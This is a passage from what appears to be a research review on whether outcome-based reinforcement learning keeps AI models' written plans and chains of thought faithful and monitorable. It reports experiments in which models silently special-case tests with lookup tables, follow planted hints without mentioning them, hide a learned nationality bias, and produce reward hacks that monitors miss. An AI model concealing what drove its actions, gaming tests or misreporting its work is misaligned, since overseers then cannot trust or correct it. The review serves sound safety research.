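A plan can be vestigial in the same way. An agent might write "reproduce the bug, correct the function, run the tests" before every task because similar plans preceded its past successes, but choose each command based on the code in front of it. Its plan adherence could still be high if those commands happen to match the plan. Researchers can check for this by removing or swapping the plan and seeing whether the actions change. Swapping the reasoning of Okcu and colleagues' grid-world model changed its choices, so the reasoning was not vestigial by this test.

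A length penalty would probably remove much useless text, but it is itself a process reward. It would also push the model to pack more into fewer words, which could make the remaining text harder to interpret.

### Measuring how unrewarded traits spread

Training can spread traits that it doesn't reward, such as vestigial text, false promises and the name "Alice". Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (3 December 2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The researchers report that they verified it across several reinforcement learning pipelines. They want to identify which pressures make misaligned traits more common, so that developers can deal with the cause. They also argue that debates about how traits spread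 rely mostly on qualitative arguments, and that measurements would make it possible to compare and test those arguments.

A month earlier, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, had worked out a formula for how much a trait changes in one update. Give each attempt a trait score s, for example 1 if the agent took a silent shortcut and 0 if it didn't. Let T be the average score, and let ω be the probability of an attempt after the update divided by its probability before. Then

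ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω · Δs]

The covariance measures whether attempts with the trait became more likely. The other term captures changes in s for the same attempt, which can happen when s measures something inside the model. It is zero for a trait that depends only on the text, such as a silent shortcut. Evolutionary biologists know this decomposition as the Price equation, which describes how the average of a trait changes from one generation to the next. Soubki and colleagues call the spread or decline of an unrewarded trait "trait hitchhiking".

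In the worked example, suppose one update multiplies the probability of each attempt by 1 + 0.1(R − 0.465), where 0.465 is the average reward at the start. Every shortcut becomes about 5.3% more likely. When p = 0.01 and q = 0.10, this raises silent shortcuts from 9.9% to 10.4% of attempts and announced ones from 1.0% to 1.05%. The covariance in the formula is about ten times larger for silent shortcuts because there are about ten times as many of them.

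Soubki and colleagues first tested the formula on a table of 512 prompts with 16 possible actions each, where they could calculate every term exactly. They rewarded a hidden measure of quality and gave some actions a trait that had no effect on the reward. The trait spread under GRPO when it was more common among high-quality actions and declined when it was more common among low-quality ones. A trait that no action displayed couldn't spread. Likewise, if an agent never announces a shortcut in its plan, outcome training has no announcements to reinforce.

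They then trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small language model, on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included a suggested answer from another person, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. The share of correct suggestions varied across training runs from 10% to 90%. To measure sycophancy, they gave the trained models questions with a wrong suggestion and checked whether changing the suggestion changed the answer. The formula's predictions closely matched the measured changes. Models trained with suggestions that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong suggestion.

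This result is not very surprising, because with four options, a model that can't do the arithmetic gets 25% by guessing and 50% by copying a suggestion that is right half the time. Copying was therefore a good strategy in training, not just a side effect of one. Because the model answered with a single letter, the experiment doesn't show whether it would have admitted to copying.

The formula follows from the definitions of T and ω, so its close match with measurement tests only whether researchers can estimate the covariance accurately from a limited sample of attempts. To do that, they need the model from both before and after the update, because ω compares the two. Researchers can therefore use the formula to show that silent shortcuts spread because they were among the attempts that training reinforced, but not to explain why they were among those attempts or to predict from the reward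 alone how an agent will behave after thousands of updates. With saved copies of the model, a developer could still use the formula to study plans, scoring each attempt for unannounced departures to see when in training they began to spread.

### No reason to be faithful is not a reason to be unfaithful

An outcome reward favours neither keeping to a plan nor breaking it for its own sake, because neither of the two terms gives a bonus for adherence or deception. An agent that begins training with a strong habit of doing what it said may keep that habit. In the swapped version of the worked example, the share of attempts that matched the plan rose from 99.1% to almost 100%.

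Training on outcomes can narrow the gap between plan and action even when the agent gets no reward for following its plan. Suppose an agent follows its plan in 60% of attempts and passes half of those, but passes only a quarter of the attempts in which it departs from the plan. Its average reward is 0.4, while attempts that follow the plan average 0.5, so training makes them more common. This could easily happen where plans are good and most departures are mistakes.

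Whether outcome training increases or decreases departures from the plan depends on which departures raise the reward. If they are mostly shortcuts that pass the tests more often than the planned work does, training should increase them. The worked example assumes this by giving the shortcut an expected reward of 1 and the fix 0.4. A justified change of plan also tends to raise the reward, and the reward is the same whether or not the agent writes the change down first.

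Under this theory, whether outcome training increases unannounced departures from the plan depends on the task, the model and the stage of training. An increase would be most likely when the task offers an easy shortcut, the model can take it without planning it in writing, and the model already tends to write respectable plans. Penalising an agent for announcing the shortcut would also affect the result, because announcing it would then earn less reward than taking it unannounced.

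## When does a model need its written plan in order to succeed?

A model needs its written plan when a task takes more reasoning than it can do without writing. On such tasks, the outcome reward favours plans that drive the model's actions. This is the strongest reply to the argument that outcome training doesn't favour any kind of plan, and experiments support it on tasks where models do need the plan. But many training tasks don't require a written plan, and newer models can do more without writing anything down.

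### How need ties the actions to the plan

A language model does a fixed amount of computation, called a forward pass, for each token it produces. If a calculation has more successive steps than fit into one pass, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back. A bug-fixing agent may need to do this when it traces a value through six functions to find where the value goes wrong. It notes what each function returns, and its edit depends on the last note.

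A small formula shows what an outcome reward does here. Let c be the chance that the plan contains the right result, u the chance that the agent's edit relies on the plan, and g the chance that the agent gets the edit right when it ignores the plan. If relying on a wrong result always fails, the average reward is

J = u·c + (1 − u)·g

The slope of J with respect to u is c − g, and its slope with respect to c is u. Training therefore makes the agent rely on its plan more whenever the plan is right more often than the unaided attempt. The more the agent relies on the plan, the harder training pushes towards correct plans. A correct plan and a habit of using it thus strengthen each other, whereas in the earlier shortcut example, announcing the shortcut and taking it silently were substitutes, so once one became routine the other earned almost nothing extra.

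The reply fails when c − g is small or negative. With c = 0.6 and g = 0.1, the slope in u is 0.5. If the agent gets better at unaided edits and g reaches 0.6, the slope is zero. Above 0.6, training pushes the agent to ignore its plan. The same happens from the start if the model doesn't know how to write useful working, because c is low.

An agent may also need to reason in writing before each command without needing the plan it wrote at the start. In Oota and colleagues' household tasks, a plan barely raised DeepSeek-V4's success rate, so an outcome reward would have done little to reinforce using the plan.

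### The test with simple and complex hints

Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to oversight in *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*. They distinguish two roles for a chain of thought. It can be a rationalisation, written to justify an answer the model has already reached, in which case it need not include the true reason for the answer. Or it can be part of the computation, in which case the model has to write down the steps that lead to the answer, and a reader can see them.

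Researchers gave Gemini models hard multiple-choice science questions with a hint that pointed to a wrong answer. Simple hints put the wrong answer in the data surrounding the question, where the model could copy it. Complex hints gave a rule, such as a remainder calculation, whose result identified the wrong answer. The models couldn't reliably apply the rule without writing. They followed simple hints far more often than chance would explain and often didn't mention them. They rarely followed complex hints, and when they did, they often wrote out the calculation.

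Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, repeated the test on eleven models from six families. They used only questions that each model could usually answer without a hint, because a model might follow any hint on a question it can't answer. They measured the share of questions on which the model followed the hint without mentioning it, minus the share on which it chose the same wrong answer with no hint. For simple hints, this difference ranged from 3 percentage points (gpt-oss-120b and Nemotron3-120b) to 38 (GPT-5.5). For complex hints, it fell close to zero in most models, and to 5 points in GPT-5.5. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed complex hints often, but it almost always mentioned them.

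The exceptions weaken the result a little. Qwen3.5-122B still showed 17 points of concealed following on complex hints, although it was given a different kind of complex hint from the other models. Three open models showed little or no difference between the two kinds of hint, mostly because they seldom followed simple hints silently. The experiment also doesn't show whether a model ignored a complex hint because it couldn't work out the answer, or because writing out the calculation made it less inclined to accept a planted one. Only the first explanation would be evidence that the computation has to appear in the text.

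Dhoot and colleagues also measured the need for written reasoning directly, as a model's accuracy at working out the hint with reasoning minus its accuracy when forced to answer at once. Across five types of hint at three levels of difficulty, the need depended on the model as much as on the task. Most models could solve small logic puzzles without written reasoning, but gpt-oss-120b needed it. Most models needed written reasoning to multiply large numbers, but it added at most 12 percentage points to Opus 4.8's accuracy and between 44 and 56 to GPT-5.5's.

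More surprisingly, models tended to write out how they had used a hint even when they could have worked it out silently. The rate at which they followed a hint without mentioning it never exceeded 30% for any combination of model and hint type, including those where they had almost no need to write out their reasoning. Much of the openness in these tests is therefore a habit and not a necessity. Dhoot and colleagues conjecture that later training entrenches the habit, but when they followed OLMo-3 through its training stages, outcome training didn't make it any more candid about hints. They also warn that the habit, unlike a necessity, could disappear if training punished it.

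### Reasoning can be necessary and still leave out a cause

A model may need its written reasoning to reach the answer without needing it for the factor a reader wants to know about. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, which tested four models from the Qwen-3 and Gemma-4 families on difficult prediction tasks, including medical diagnosis.

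They compared how often a model reached the right diagnosis when the prompt included an attribute, such as the patient's sex, and when it didn't. If these rates are p₁ and p₀, the share of correct answers that must owe something to the attribute is at least

R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

If a model is right 50% of the time with the attribute and 40% without it, R is 0.2. Reasoning that a reader can rely on should then mention the attribute's influence in at least a fifth of the correct answers. To rule out rationalisation, Bürger and colleagues kept only cases where the model had less than a 1% chance of answering correctly without reasoning.

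Even there, sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers and a clinical attribute at least 24%, and the models almost never mentioned either influence. These percentages are minimums for the whole set, and the method can't identify which answers either attribute changed. Sex is legitimate medical evidence, so these influences were not shortcuts, but a reader of the reasoning would rarely have known about them.

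Bürger and colleagues explain this by distinguishing several ways reasoning can be necessary. The model may need reasoning to reach the answer at all, or to handle the particular factor in question. In the most demanding case, it needs to spend many consecutive reasoning steps on that factor. They expect reliable monitoring only in this last case, and only if training hasn't taught the model to disguise its reasoning.

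A bug-fixing agent may need its written notes to succeed and still leave out something that guided its work. For example, it may need a page of notes to trace a value through six functions, but find the right file in a single forward pass because it remembers the published fix. That memory never appears in the notes. Special-casing the input that the tests use also takes little reasoning, so an agent can do it after any plan. A shortcut that involves reverse-engineering how the tests are built is more likely to need several written steps, and the outcome reward would then favour writing them.

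### What happened to reasoning on 40 puzzles

According to the formula above, outcome training should strengthen the tie between reasoning and answers on some tasks and weaken it on others. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, a paper at the machine learning conference ICML, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) tested this on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of automatically scored puzzles. Their main model was Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model that could follow instructions but had not yet had reinforcement learning for reasoning. They used two scores to measure the reasoning before and after training.

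Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR) captures how much the model's answer depends on what it wrote. The researchers cut the reasoning off after k of its T tokens, force the model to answer, and record the probability p_k that it gives to its eventual answer. They compare this with p_T, the probability after the full reasoning, and average over every cut-off point:

CIR = (1/T) · Σₖ JS(p_k, p_T)

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a distance between two probability distributions that is zero when they are the same. Suppose the model gives its answer a probability of 0.2 until halfway through the reasoning, and 0.9 after that. The JS divergence between these two probabilities is about 0.28 (with natural logarithms), so CIR is 0.14. If the jump comes after the first tenth of the text, CIR is only 0.03. A low score can therefore mean that the answer was settled before the model started writing,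 or that it was settled early and the model kept writing.

Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR) measures whether the reasoning is clear enough for another model to use. The researchers delete the answer from the reasoning and ask GPT-4o mini for the answer twice, once with the original question and once with the reasoning alone. SR is 1 if the two replies agree and 0 if they don't. Reasoning can pass this test with steps missing, so a score near zero is strong evidence that the text is vague.

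During training, CIR fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and SR on 17. CIR ended below 0.1 on 18 tasks, so cutting the reasoning short hardly changed the answer on those tasks. Outcome training thus had no consistent effect, as expected from the indifference argument.

The reasoning that lost its function often still looked like a plan. On puzzles that required a series of matrix operations, the model became more accurate while its text shrank to a high-level outline or a partial restatement of the instructions, without any of the intermediate matrices. On geometry problems, its text instead became more detailed, and it wrote out slopes, line equations and the final intersection.

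Both scores rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. SR fell on 63% of the tasks with smaller gains. Changes in SR were correlated with changes in accuracy (rank correlation 0.57), but the correlation for CIR was 0.17, which is not statistically significant. A large gain in accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the model has come to depend on its reasoning.

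Tasks with clear reasoning before training also tended to have clear reasoning afterwards (correlations of 0.62 for SR and 0.40 for CIR). This fits the earlier theory that outcome training largely reinforces habits the model already has.

#### Training the same model without reasoning

Low scores on the two measures might mean only that the measures are poor. To check, Yu and colleagues trained the same model on the same tasks with a prompt that made it answer immediately. On tasks where both scores had ended below 0.15, the model that answered directly did as well as the one that reasoned, and on average about 5 percentage points better. On the other tasks, the model that reasoned did 18 points better.

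This is the study's best evidence for the necessity argument. When writing helped the model learn the task, outcome training left reasoning that was causally important, clear, or both, but otherwise the text decayed. The control is also more convincing than removing the reasoning from a finished model, which may do badly only because it has never practised answering directly.

#### Teaching the model to reason first

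How much a model needs its written plan also depends on its skill at writing useful steps, which is c in the formula. Yu and colleagues took eight tasks on which both scores were close to zero. They collected worked solutions from o3-mini, a stronger OpenAI model, which they asked to explain each step as if to a student. They trained the small model to imitate 2, 8, 64 or 512 of these solutions, leaving out the final answers, and then ran the usual outcome training.

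| Worked solutions imitated first | CIR after outcome training | SR after outcome training |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | about 0.18–0.28 | about 0.45–0.5 |
| 64 | about 0.4 | about 0.65 |
| 512 | about 0.4 | about 0.75 |

Every run used the same reward, but accuracy levelled off at around 30% without the worked solutions and finished at roughly 50–63% with larger sets of them. Written reasoning was therefore useful on these tasks, but the model trained without them rarely produced any that worked, so outcome training had little useful reasoning to reinforce. That model learned what it could by answering more or less directly. A developer who saw only its results might wrongly conclude that the tasks didn't need reasoning.

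#### Adding the two scores to the reward

Yu and colleagues also tried to improve the reasoning without worked solutions, by adding one of the scores to the reward for each attempt:

reward = outcome + α · SR, or reward = outcome + β · CIR

To save computing time, they calculated CIR at ten cut-off points instead of at every token. Weights of α = 1 and β = 1 worked best. Rewarding either score generally raised both, and accuracy stayed about the same as with the outcome reward alone. On tasks the model could hardly do, the extra reward didn't reliably improve accuracy, since it contains no information about how to solve the puzzle.

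The most obvious way for a model to game SR is to copy the question into its reasoning, which makes the other model's two replies agree. Yu and colleagues therefore checked the results with a stricter version that first removes any paraphrase of the question, and the gains remained. A subtler way to game CIR would be to stay undecided until the last few lines of the reasoning, whether or not the earlier lines contribute to the answer. The stricter check does not directly address this.

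With α = 1, a wrong answer with self-sufficient reasoning gets the same reward as a right answer with vague reasoning. Encouragingly, accuracy held up anyway, but these are puzzles with one answer each. An agent's plan precedes dozens of actions, some of which depend on things the agent discovers later. The nearest equivalent of CIR for agents is the removal check for vestigial plans. Neither score would penalise an agent for leaving a shortcut out of its plan if the plan still determined most of its actions.

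### Is the need shrinking?

The necessity argument could weaken in two ways as models improve. They might solve harder problems without writing, which would raise g in the formula. They might also become better at controlling what they write, so that a reader would learn less even from necessary reasoning. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) studied both possibilities.

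OpenAI found that models get better at reasoning without a chain of thought as their perplexity falls. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, and lowering it is a main aim of pretraining, when a model learns from text before any reinforcement learning. Some changes to the model's architecture have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can make models better at controlling their chains of thought. OpenAI calls both abilities imperfect proxies for how easily a model can be monitored through its reasoning, but concludes that this monitoring will get harder as models become more capable.

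The post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) gathers further evidence for the link with perplexity and urges every leading developer to publish its own figures. The link is a correlation across models, which also differ in size and data. Still, it implies that ordinary progress in pretraining can reduce the need for written reasoning even if the reward doesn't change. Some tasks that once required a model to write out its reasoning would then no longer require it, and outcome training on those tasks would no longer tie the model's actions to its text.

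#### Why OpenAI's two findings on control seem to conflict

In March 2026 OpenAI had reported the opposite about reinforcement learning. In *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, OpenAI tested 13 reasoning models on more than 13,000 tasks, each pairing a problem with an instruction about the reasoning, such as writing only in lowercase or avoiding a certain word. The models followed the instruction in 0.1% to 15.4% of cases. They often kept failing even after writing in their reasoning that they were not complying.

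Larger models did somewhat better, but longer reasoning and more reinforcement learning both made control worse. In OLMo-3-7B, an open model trained on maths, the score fell more than tenfold during reinforcement learning. The researchers' summary, *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought*, reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 obeyed such instructions 2.7% of the time in its reasoning and 61.9% in its final answers. Models also had less control over their reasoning when they needed it to answer correctly, which supports the necessity argument.

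The two results are compatible if the effect of reinforcement learning depends on what it rewards and what the model has already learned. The tenfold fall comes from a 7-billion-parameter model whose reinforcement learning used only maths. A reward for correct maths answers does not depend on whether the model obeys instructions about its reasoning, so that ability can decline. The November result shows only that reinforcement learning can raise control. Training that includes many instruction-following tasks may well do so, and fine-tuning on even a few hundred examples of reasoning that obeys instructions raises control in open models. Model-generated data is a separate influence and might contain such examples.

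Some of the fall in March could also reflect the length of the reasoning rather than reinforcement learning itself, because longer reasoning is harder to control and training on maths often makes reasoning longer. But length can't explain the whole reversal. *Astra is hard to monitor* (2026), a commentary on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra that also points out the clash with the March study, quotes figures for chains of thought of similar length, between 750 and 1,250 tokens. Astra obeyed the instructions in 60.9% of them. Two earlier OpenAI models managed it far less often: GPT-5.5 Thinking obeyed in 1.7% of cases and GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1%.

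In March, OpenAI had said that it didn't know why control was so low or whether it would stay low. The later figures suggest that low control was specific to particular models, not a general result of outcome training. But the figures measure whether a model follows an explicit instruction, and a model that can do this won't necessarily disguise its reasoning when nobody has asked it to.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that Astra's chain of thought is less monitorable than those of earlier models in the company's standard evaluations. The UK AI Security Institute found a similar trend in its pre-release tests of new models. In these tests, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than expected.

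Harder tasks could restore some of a model's need to write out its reasoning. Dhoot and colleagues argue that dangerous capabilities probably lie near the limit of what a model can do, where it still has to write, and developers keep giving agents longer and harder tasks. Whether models will need to write depends on whether tasks get harder faster than models improve at unwritten reasoning. Whether they need to write their plans also depends on which part of the task is hard. If an agent has to write to understand a large codebase but can immediately see a shortcut that satisfies the tests, outcome training will reward careful notes about the codebase and still leave the shortcut out of the plan.

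## What happened to faithfulness when reasoning models were trained on outcomes?

Outcome training made models' reasoning more faithful in some experiments and less faithful in others. In the largest models, the gains came early and then stopped. When the reward favoured a shortcut, models almost always learned it and rarely mentioned it. Most of these experiments use questions that a model answers in a single response. They test whether the reasoning mentions what decided the answer, not whether an agent does what it planned.

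### Hints that change the answer

Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic measured faithfulness with paired questions in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave a model a multiple-choice question, then the same question with a hint added, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A, or a block of made-up metadata containing an answer. If the model answers D to the plain question and C when the hint points to C, the hint very probably changed its answer, so faithful reasoning should mention it.

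Averaged over several kinds of hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it had used 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. For hints that included a note telling the model it had gained unauthorised access to the answer, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. The reasoning that left out the hint was on average much longer than the reasoning that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

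Some models do much better on similar tests. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) examined hard science questions on which a hint had changed the model's answer. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, acknowledged the hint's influence in 89% of cases, while a 14-billion-parameter model trained on R1's outputs did so in 54%.

An omitted hint is also weaker evidence of false reasoning than it first appears. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) shows that a hint can change the reasoning without being named in it. In one example, the model read "electrical path" in the question as a physical path that must stay unobstructed. Steps like these may really lead to the answer, so they would predict it well, but they would explain it badly because a reader can't tell why the model adopted such a strained reading.

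### Training Claude on hard problems

Chen and colleagues expected outcome training to make Claude mention a larger share of the hints. They had noticed that unfaithful reasoning seldom helped a model reach its answer. They thought harder problems would teach the model to rely on its chain of thought, and that it would then write down more of what influenced it. They trained an early snapshot of Claude 3.7 Sonnet to find correct answers to challenging maths and coding problems, and ran the hint test during training.

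The share rose at first, by a relative 63% on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, and 41% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. It then levelled off at 28% and 20%, and much more training did not raise it further. If the relative gains are measured up to those plateaus, Claude started at about 17% and 14%, so training added roughly 11 and 6 percentage points.

The rise in faithfulness counts against the claim that outcome training always weakens the link between reasoning and answers. The plateau supports the weaker claim that outcome rewards alone don't ensure that link, which Yu and colleagues also concluded from their puzzles. Chen and colleagues did not train a second copy of the snapshot without the outcome reward, so the reward may not be the only cause of the rise.

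Models were less faithful on harder questions, and the lower plateau on GPQA fits this. Harder questions should require more written reasoning, but copying a hint requires none, and a model that can't solve the question gains more by copying. The result is therefore compatible with the argument that a model's written reasoning is tied to its answer when the model needs that reasoning to reach it. In the experiments where difficulty did make models candid, the researchers had made the hint itself hard to use.

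### Does the early gain last in other models?

OpenAI saw a similar early rise in its own training runs. In *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025), Guan, Wang and colleagues measured how well a monitor, usually GPT-5 Thinking, could detect specific behaviours from a model's chain of thought. Their score is

monitorability = (share of real cases the monitor flags) × (share of other cases it leaves alone)

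A monitor that guesses by coin flip scores 0.25. The evaluations included questions with hints, coding tasks that a model could pass only by subverting the tests, and tasks in which the model had secret instructions to sabotage a codebase.

Guan and colleagues ran these tests on early versions of o3 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max at many points during reinforcement learning. In both, average monitorability rose considerably at the start and then stayed mostly steady, apart from a marked dip halfway through the Codex Max run. They concluded that reinforcement learning did not materially reduce monitorability at the scale of OpenAI's largest runs. This is the strongest evidence against the thesis, because it comes from real training runs for leading models.

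In the o3 run, monitorability fell on three of the simpler tests, though the average doesn't show this. Two of them used hints, and scores there probably fell because the model wrote less on those questions as training went on. In the third, the model had almost stopped showing the behaviour being tested, so the score was mostly noise. Across training, monitorability rose and fell with the amount of reasoning the model wrote, so a reward that penalises length could well produce a different trend.

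Two runs are also a small sample, and they don't isolate the effect of a pass/fail reward. The researchers found final answers that seemed designed to fool a reward model, which suggests that part of the reward came from a grader that read the answer. OpenAI later found that reinforcement learning can give models more control over their reasoning, which is another reason not to assume the curve stays flat for newer models.

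Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) ran a cleaner test of the outcome reward in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*. They used GRPO to train two small open models, with 1.5 billion and 4 billion parameters, on a reward for accuracy and format only. The training tasks differed between runs. The table gives the average change in monitorability on the same 0-to-1 scale.

| Training tasks | Gain by the best point in steps 0–300 | Further gain in steps 300–800 |
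|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| All four kinds | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| All except instruction following | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Code | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Maths | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

The early column somewhat overstates the gains because it reports the best point in the first 300 steps, which random variation alone would make positive. Still, the larger models show the same pattern of an early rise followed by little or no further gain. The choice of training tasks mattered a lot. In the larger of the two models, training on science made monitorability much worse on code questions and on a test of deliberate underperformance. The smaller model had an average score of 0.21 when trained only on problems it rarely solved, compared with 0.39 when trained on problems it usually solved. Xiong and colleagues suggest that a model that rarely succeeds gets too little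 reinforcement to develop a consistent way of reasoning.

They also looked inside the models for the cause of the gains. Monitorability tended to be higher when the model's outputs had become less varied and when its reasoning and answers attended more to the prompt, and lower when its answers attended more to the reasoning. A model might therefore mention a hint more often because it attends more to the prompt, without basing its answer more on its written reasoning.

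To check this, they changed the conclusion at the end of the reasoning and recorded whether the answer changed too. The two measures agreed on most tasks for the larger model, but much less consistently for the smaller one outside reasoning-heavy tasks such as maths. The early gain should therefore help a monitor that looks for mentions of a hint, but it is weaker evidence that answers follow the reasoning.

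#### Separating outcome training from earlier stages

A finished model's habits may come from an earlier stage of training, so Dhoot examined the stages separately using OLMo-3, an open model whose developers published a copy after each stage. The stages were pretraining, supervised training on example answers, preference training (which teaches the model to favour one of two responses) and outcome training.

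Dhoot chose 100 questions that the pretrained model could usually answer without help, added metadata with a wrong answer, and ran each question 20 times at each stage. When the model followed this hint, a judge model decided whether the reasoning concealed the hint's influence.

In about one run in ten, the pretrained model followed the hint in the metadata. It had the highest rate of concealment, mostly because its text rambled or repeated the question without discussing the metadata. Supervised training nearly doubled how often the model followed the hint, but concealment fell to 43%, its lowest level. In about half of the runs that Dhoot describes for this stage, the model worked out the right answer, pointed out that the metadata disagreed, and gave the hinted answer anyway.

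Preference training raised concealment back above 50%. The model now often changed a constant or dropped a minus sign mid-calculation to reach the hinted answer. Outcome training left concealment about the same, but the model followed wrong hints less often than at any other stage, so the total number of hints it followed silently fell slightly.

In this model, preference training seems to have done more harm than outcome training. A smaller test on GPQA showed a similar overall pattern. But outcome training came after preference training, so the experiment can't show what outcome training would have done straight after the supervised stage.

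Jia, Benton and Easley got a less favourable result with a different model. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on ordinary maths problems and rewarded correct answers. The problems contained no hints, so the training did not reward following hints or hiding them. They tested the model on 1,000 problems with wrong hints. As training went on, it mentioned the hint in a shrinking share of the answers in which it followed one.

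The share of hints that models mentioned rose and then levelled off in Claude, stayed about the same in OLMo-3 and fell in Qwen2.5-7B. None of these comparisons includes a copy of the model trained for as long on the same tasks without the outcome reward. The results fit the argument that outcome-based training neither rewards nor penalises candour, but any mixture of results would, so they are a weak test of it. A better test is to predict the direction of the change before training.

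### When the reward favours the shortcut

Chen and colleagues also built training environments with a planted shortcut, which the experiments described so far lacked. The prompt contained a clue to a wrong answer, such as a snippet of grading code, and the model was rewarded for giving that answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet learned to exploit the clue on more than 99% of prompts, but in more than half of the environments it mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

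The model often invented an argument for the wrong answer in its reasoning. For example, when asked which factor raises the risk of cancer, a model might argue at length for "fish" and never mention the clue. In other cases, the model's reasoning favoured the factually correct option, but it then abruptly switched to the rewarded one without justification.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks were too easy to require a chain of thought. Jia, Benton and Easley used tasks closer to ordinary programming. They gave small Gemma models faulty code and the tests it had to pass, and rewarded the models when it passed. A model could repair the code or write a lookup table that paired each tested input with its expected output.

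The pass rate on visible tests quickly approached 100%, while the rate on hidden tests levelled off at around 32% as lookup tables became more common. Under ordinary GRPO, the models' reasoning almost never included the lookup table and instead described a genuine analysis of the bug. This closely resembles the nanops.py case, in which the agent writes "I'll correct the calculation" and then special-cases the tested input.

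#### Learning a rule that the prompt doesn't mention

A shortcut can also be a rule that the model discovers only through the reward. In *Do models say what they learn?* (2025), researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open chat model, on the loan task from the discussion of vestigial reasoning. The model earned up to 2 points for approving a Canadian or rejecting an American, and up to 1 more for giving a valid answer in the right format.

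Within about 150 training steps, the model had learned the rule, and it followed the rule on about 99.5% of 2,000 new applications. It never gave nationality as a reason. The words "Canadian" or "American" appeared in 43.9% of its responses, compared with 42.8% before training, and they were usually part of a summary of the application.

The written reasoning still affected the model's recommendations, however. For two applicants who differed only in nationality, with expenses $1,090 above their income, the model treated the shortfall as minor for the Canadian and as a serious risk for the American. To test how much the reasoning mattered, the researchers kept it fixed, switched the nationality in the application and had the model give its recommendation again. About 85% of recommendations stayed the same, so the model usually followed its written reasoning rather than the new nationality.

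This complicates the view that such reasoning is vestigial. A model may be able to apply the rule without reasoning, yet still follow its reasoning when it has written some. That reasoning already contains the bias, as a slanted reading of the applicant's finances. A reader who saw only the American's case would find a coherent argument that did influence the decision. To detect the bias, the reader would have to compare many cases.

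The researchers repeated the experiment with other rules, based on gender, age, education, occupation and net income. After training, the models seldom gave the deciding attribute as a reason, except under the income rules. Changes during training were mostly small, and their direction tended to depend on whether use of the attribute had been associated with correct answers before training, as the selection argument predicts. This supports that argument better than the mixed hint results do, because the researchers compared each change with a pre-training measurement. They call the work preliminary. It used one model, which its developers had already trained to behave well, and that training alone might make it avoid citing nationality or gender.

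#### The same model with a true and a false reward

To isolate the effect of the reward, Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, trained two copies of the same model on the same prompts, rewarding one for following the instructions and the other for breaking them. They repeated this on three tasks with three open models (gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b and a 30-billion-parameter Nemotron model). The table shows averages over the three models. A hack is an output that scores higher on the false reward than on the true one, and the monitorability score again runs from 0 to 1.

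| Task | True reward | False reward | Hacks, true reward | Hacks, false reward | Monitorability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | Stay within the word limit | Exceed the word limit | 0% | 100% | 0.21 |
| Judging two equally good responses | Score them equally | Prefer the one written by Gemini | 0% | 98% | 0.02 |
| Coding | Pass every test | Pass some tests and fail others | 14% | 62% | 0.16 |

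A strong monitor that read the chain of thought flagged only 18% of the hacks on average. On the writing task, the models sometimes wrote three times the permitted number of words after reasoning mainly about how to stay within the limit. On the judging task, they rarely discussed which company's model had written each response.

Because the two copies differed only in the reward, the false reward must have caused the hacking. Despite the paper's title, the experiment doesn't show that the false reward made reasoning less monitorable than before. Researchers can measure how well a monitor catches hacks only in a model that hacks, and on two of the tasks the copies with the true reward never hacked. It is safer to conclude that the models learned a new behaviour and their reasoning mostly failed to reflect it. The rewards were also extreme. Two of them contradicted the user's instructions,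 while tests in real coding environments usually match the user's intent.

To check whether the contradiction itself caused the silence, Yan and Hewitt removed the word limit from the prompt. Average monitorability barely changed, from 0.21 to 0.19, although one of the three models became easier to monitor. It had started to list more of the topics its answer would cover, and a long list gave the monitor a clue that the answer would be long.

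On the coding task, results varied widely between random seeds. In some runs the gpt-oss models kept drafting the solution in their reasoning, and the monitor could check the draft for errors. In others their reasoning shrank to phrases such as "Output code". Geodesic's simulations had suggested that chance early in training could decide which of several equally rewarded habits a model develops, and this variation looks like an example in real language models.

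### Reasoning that nobody can read

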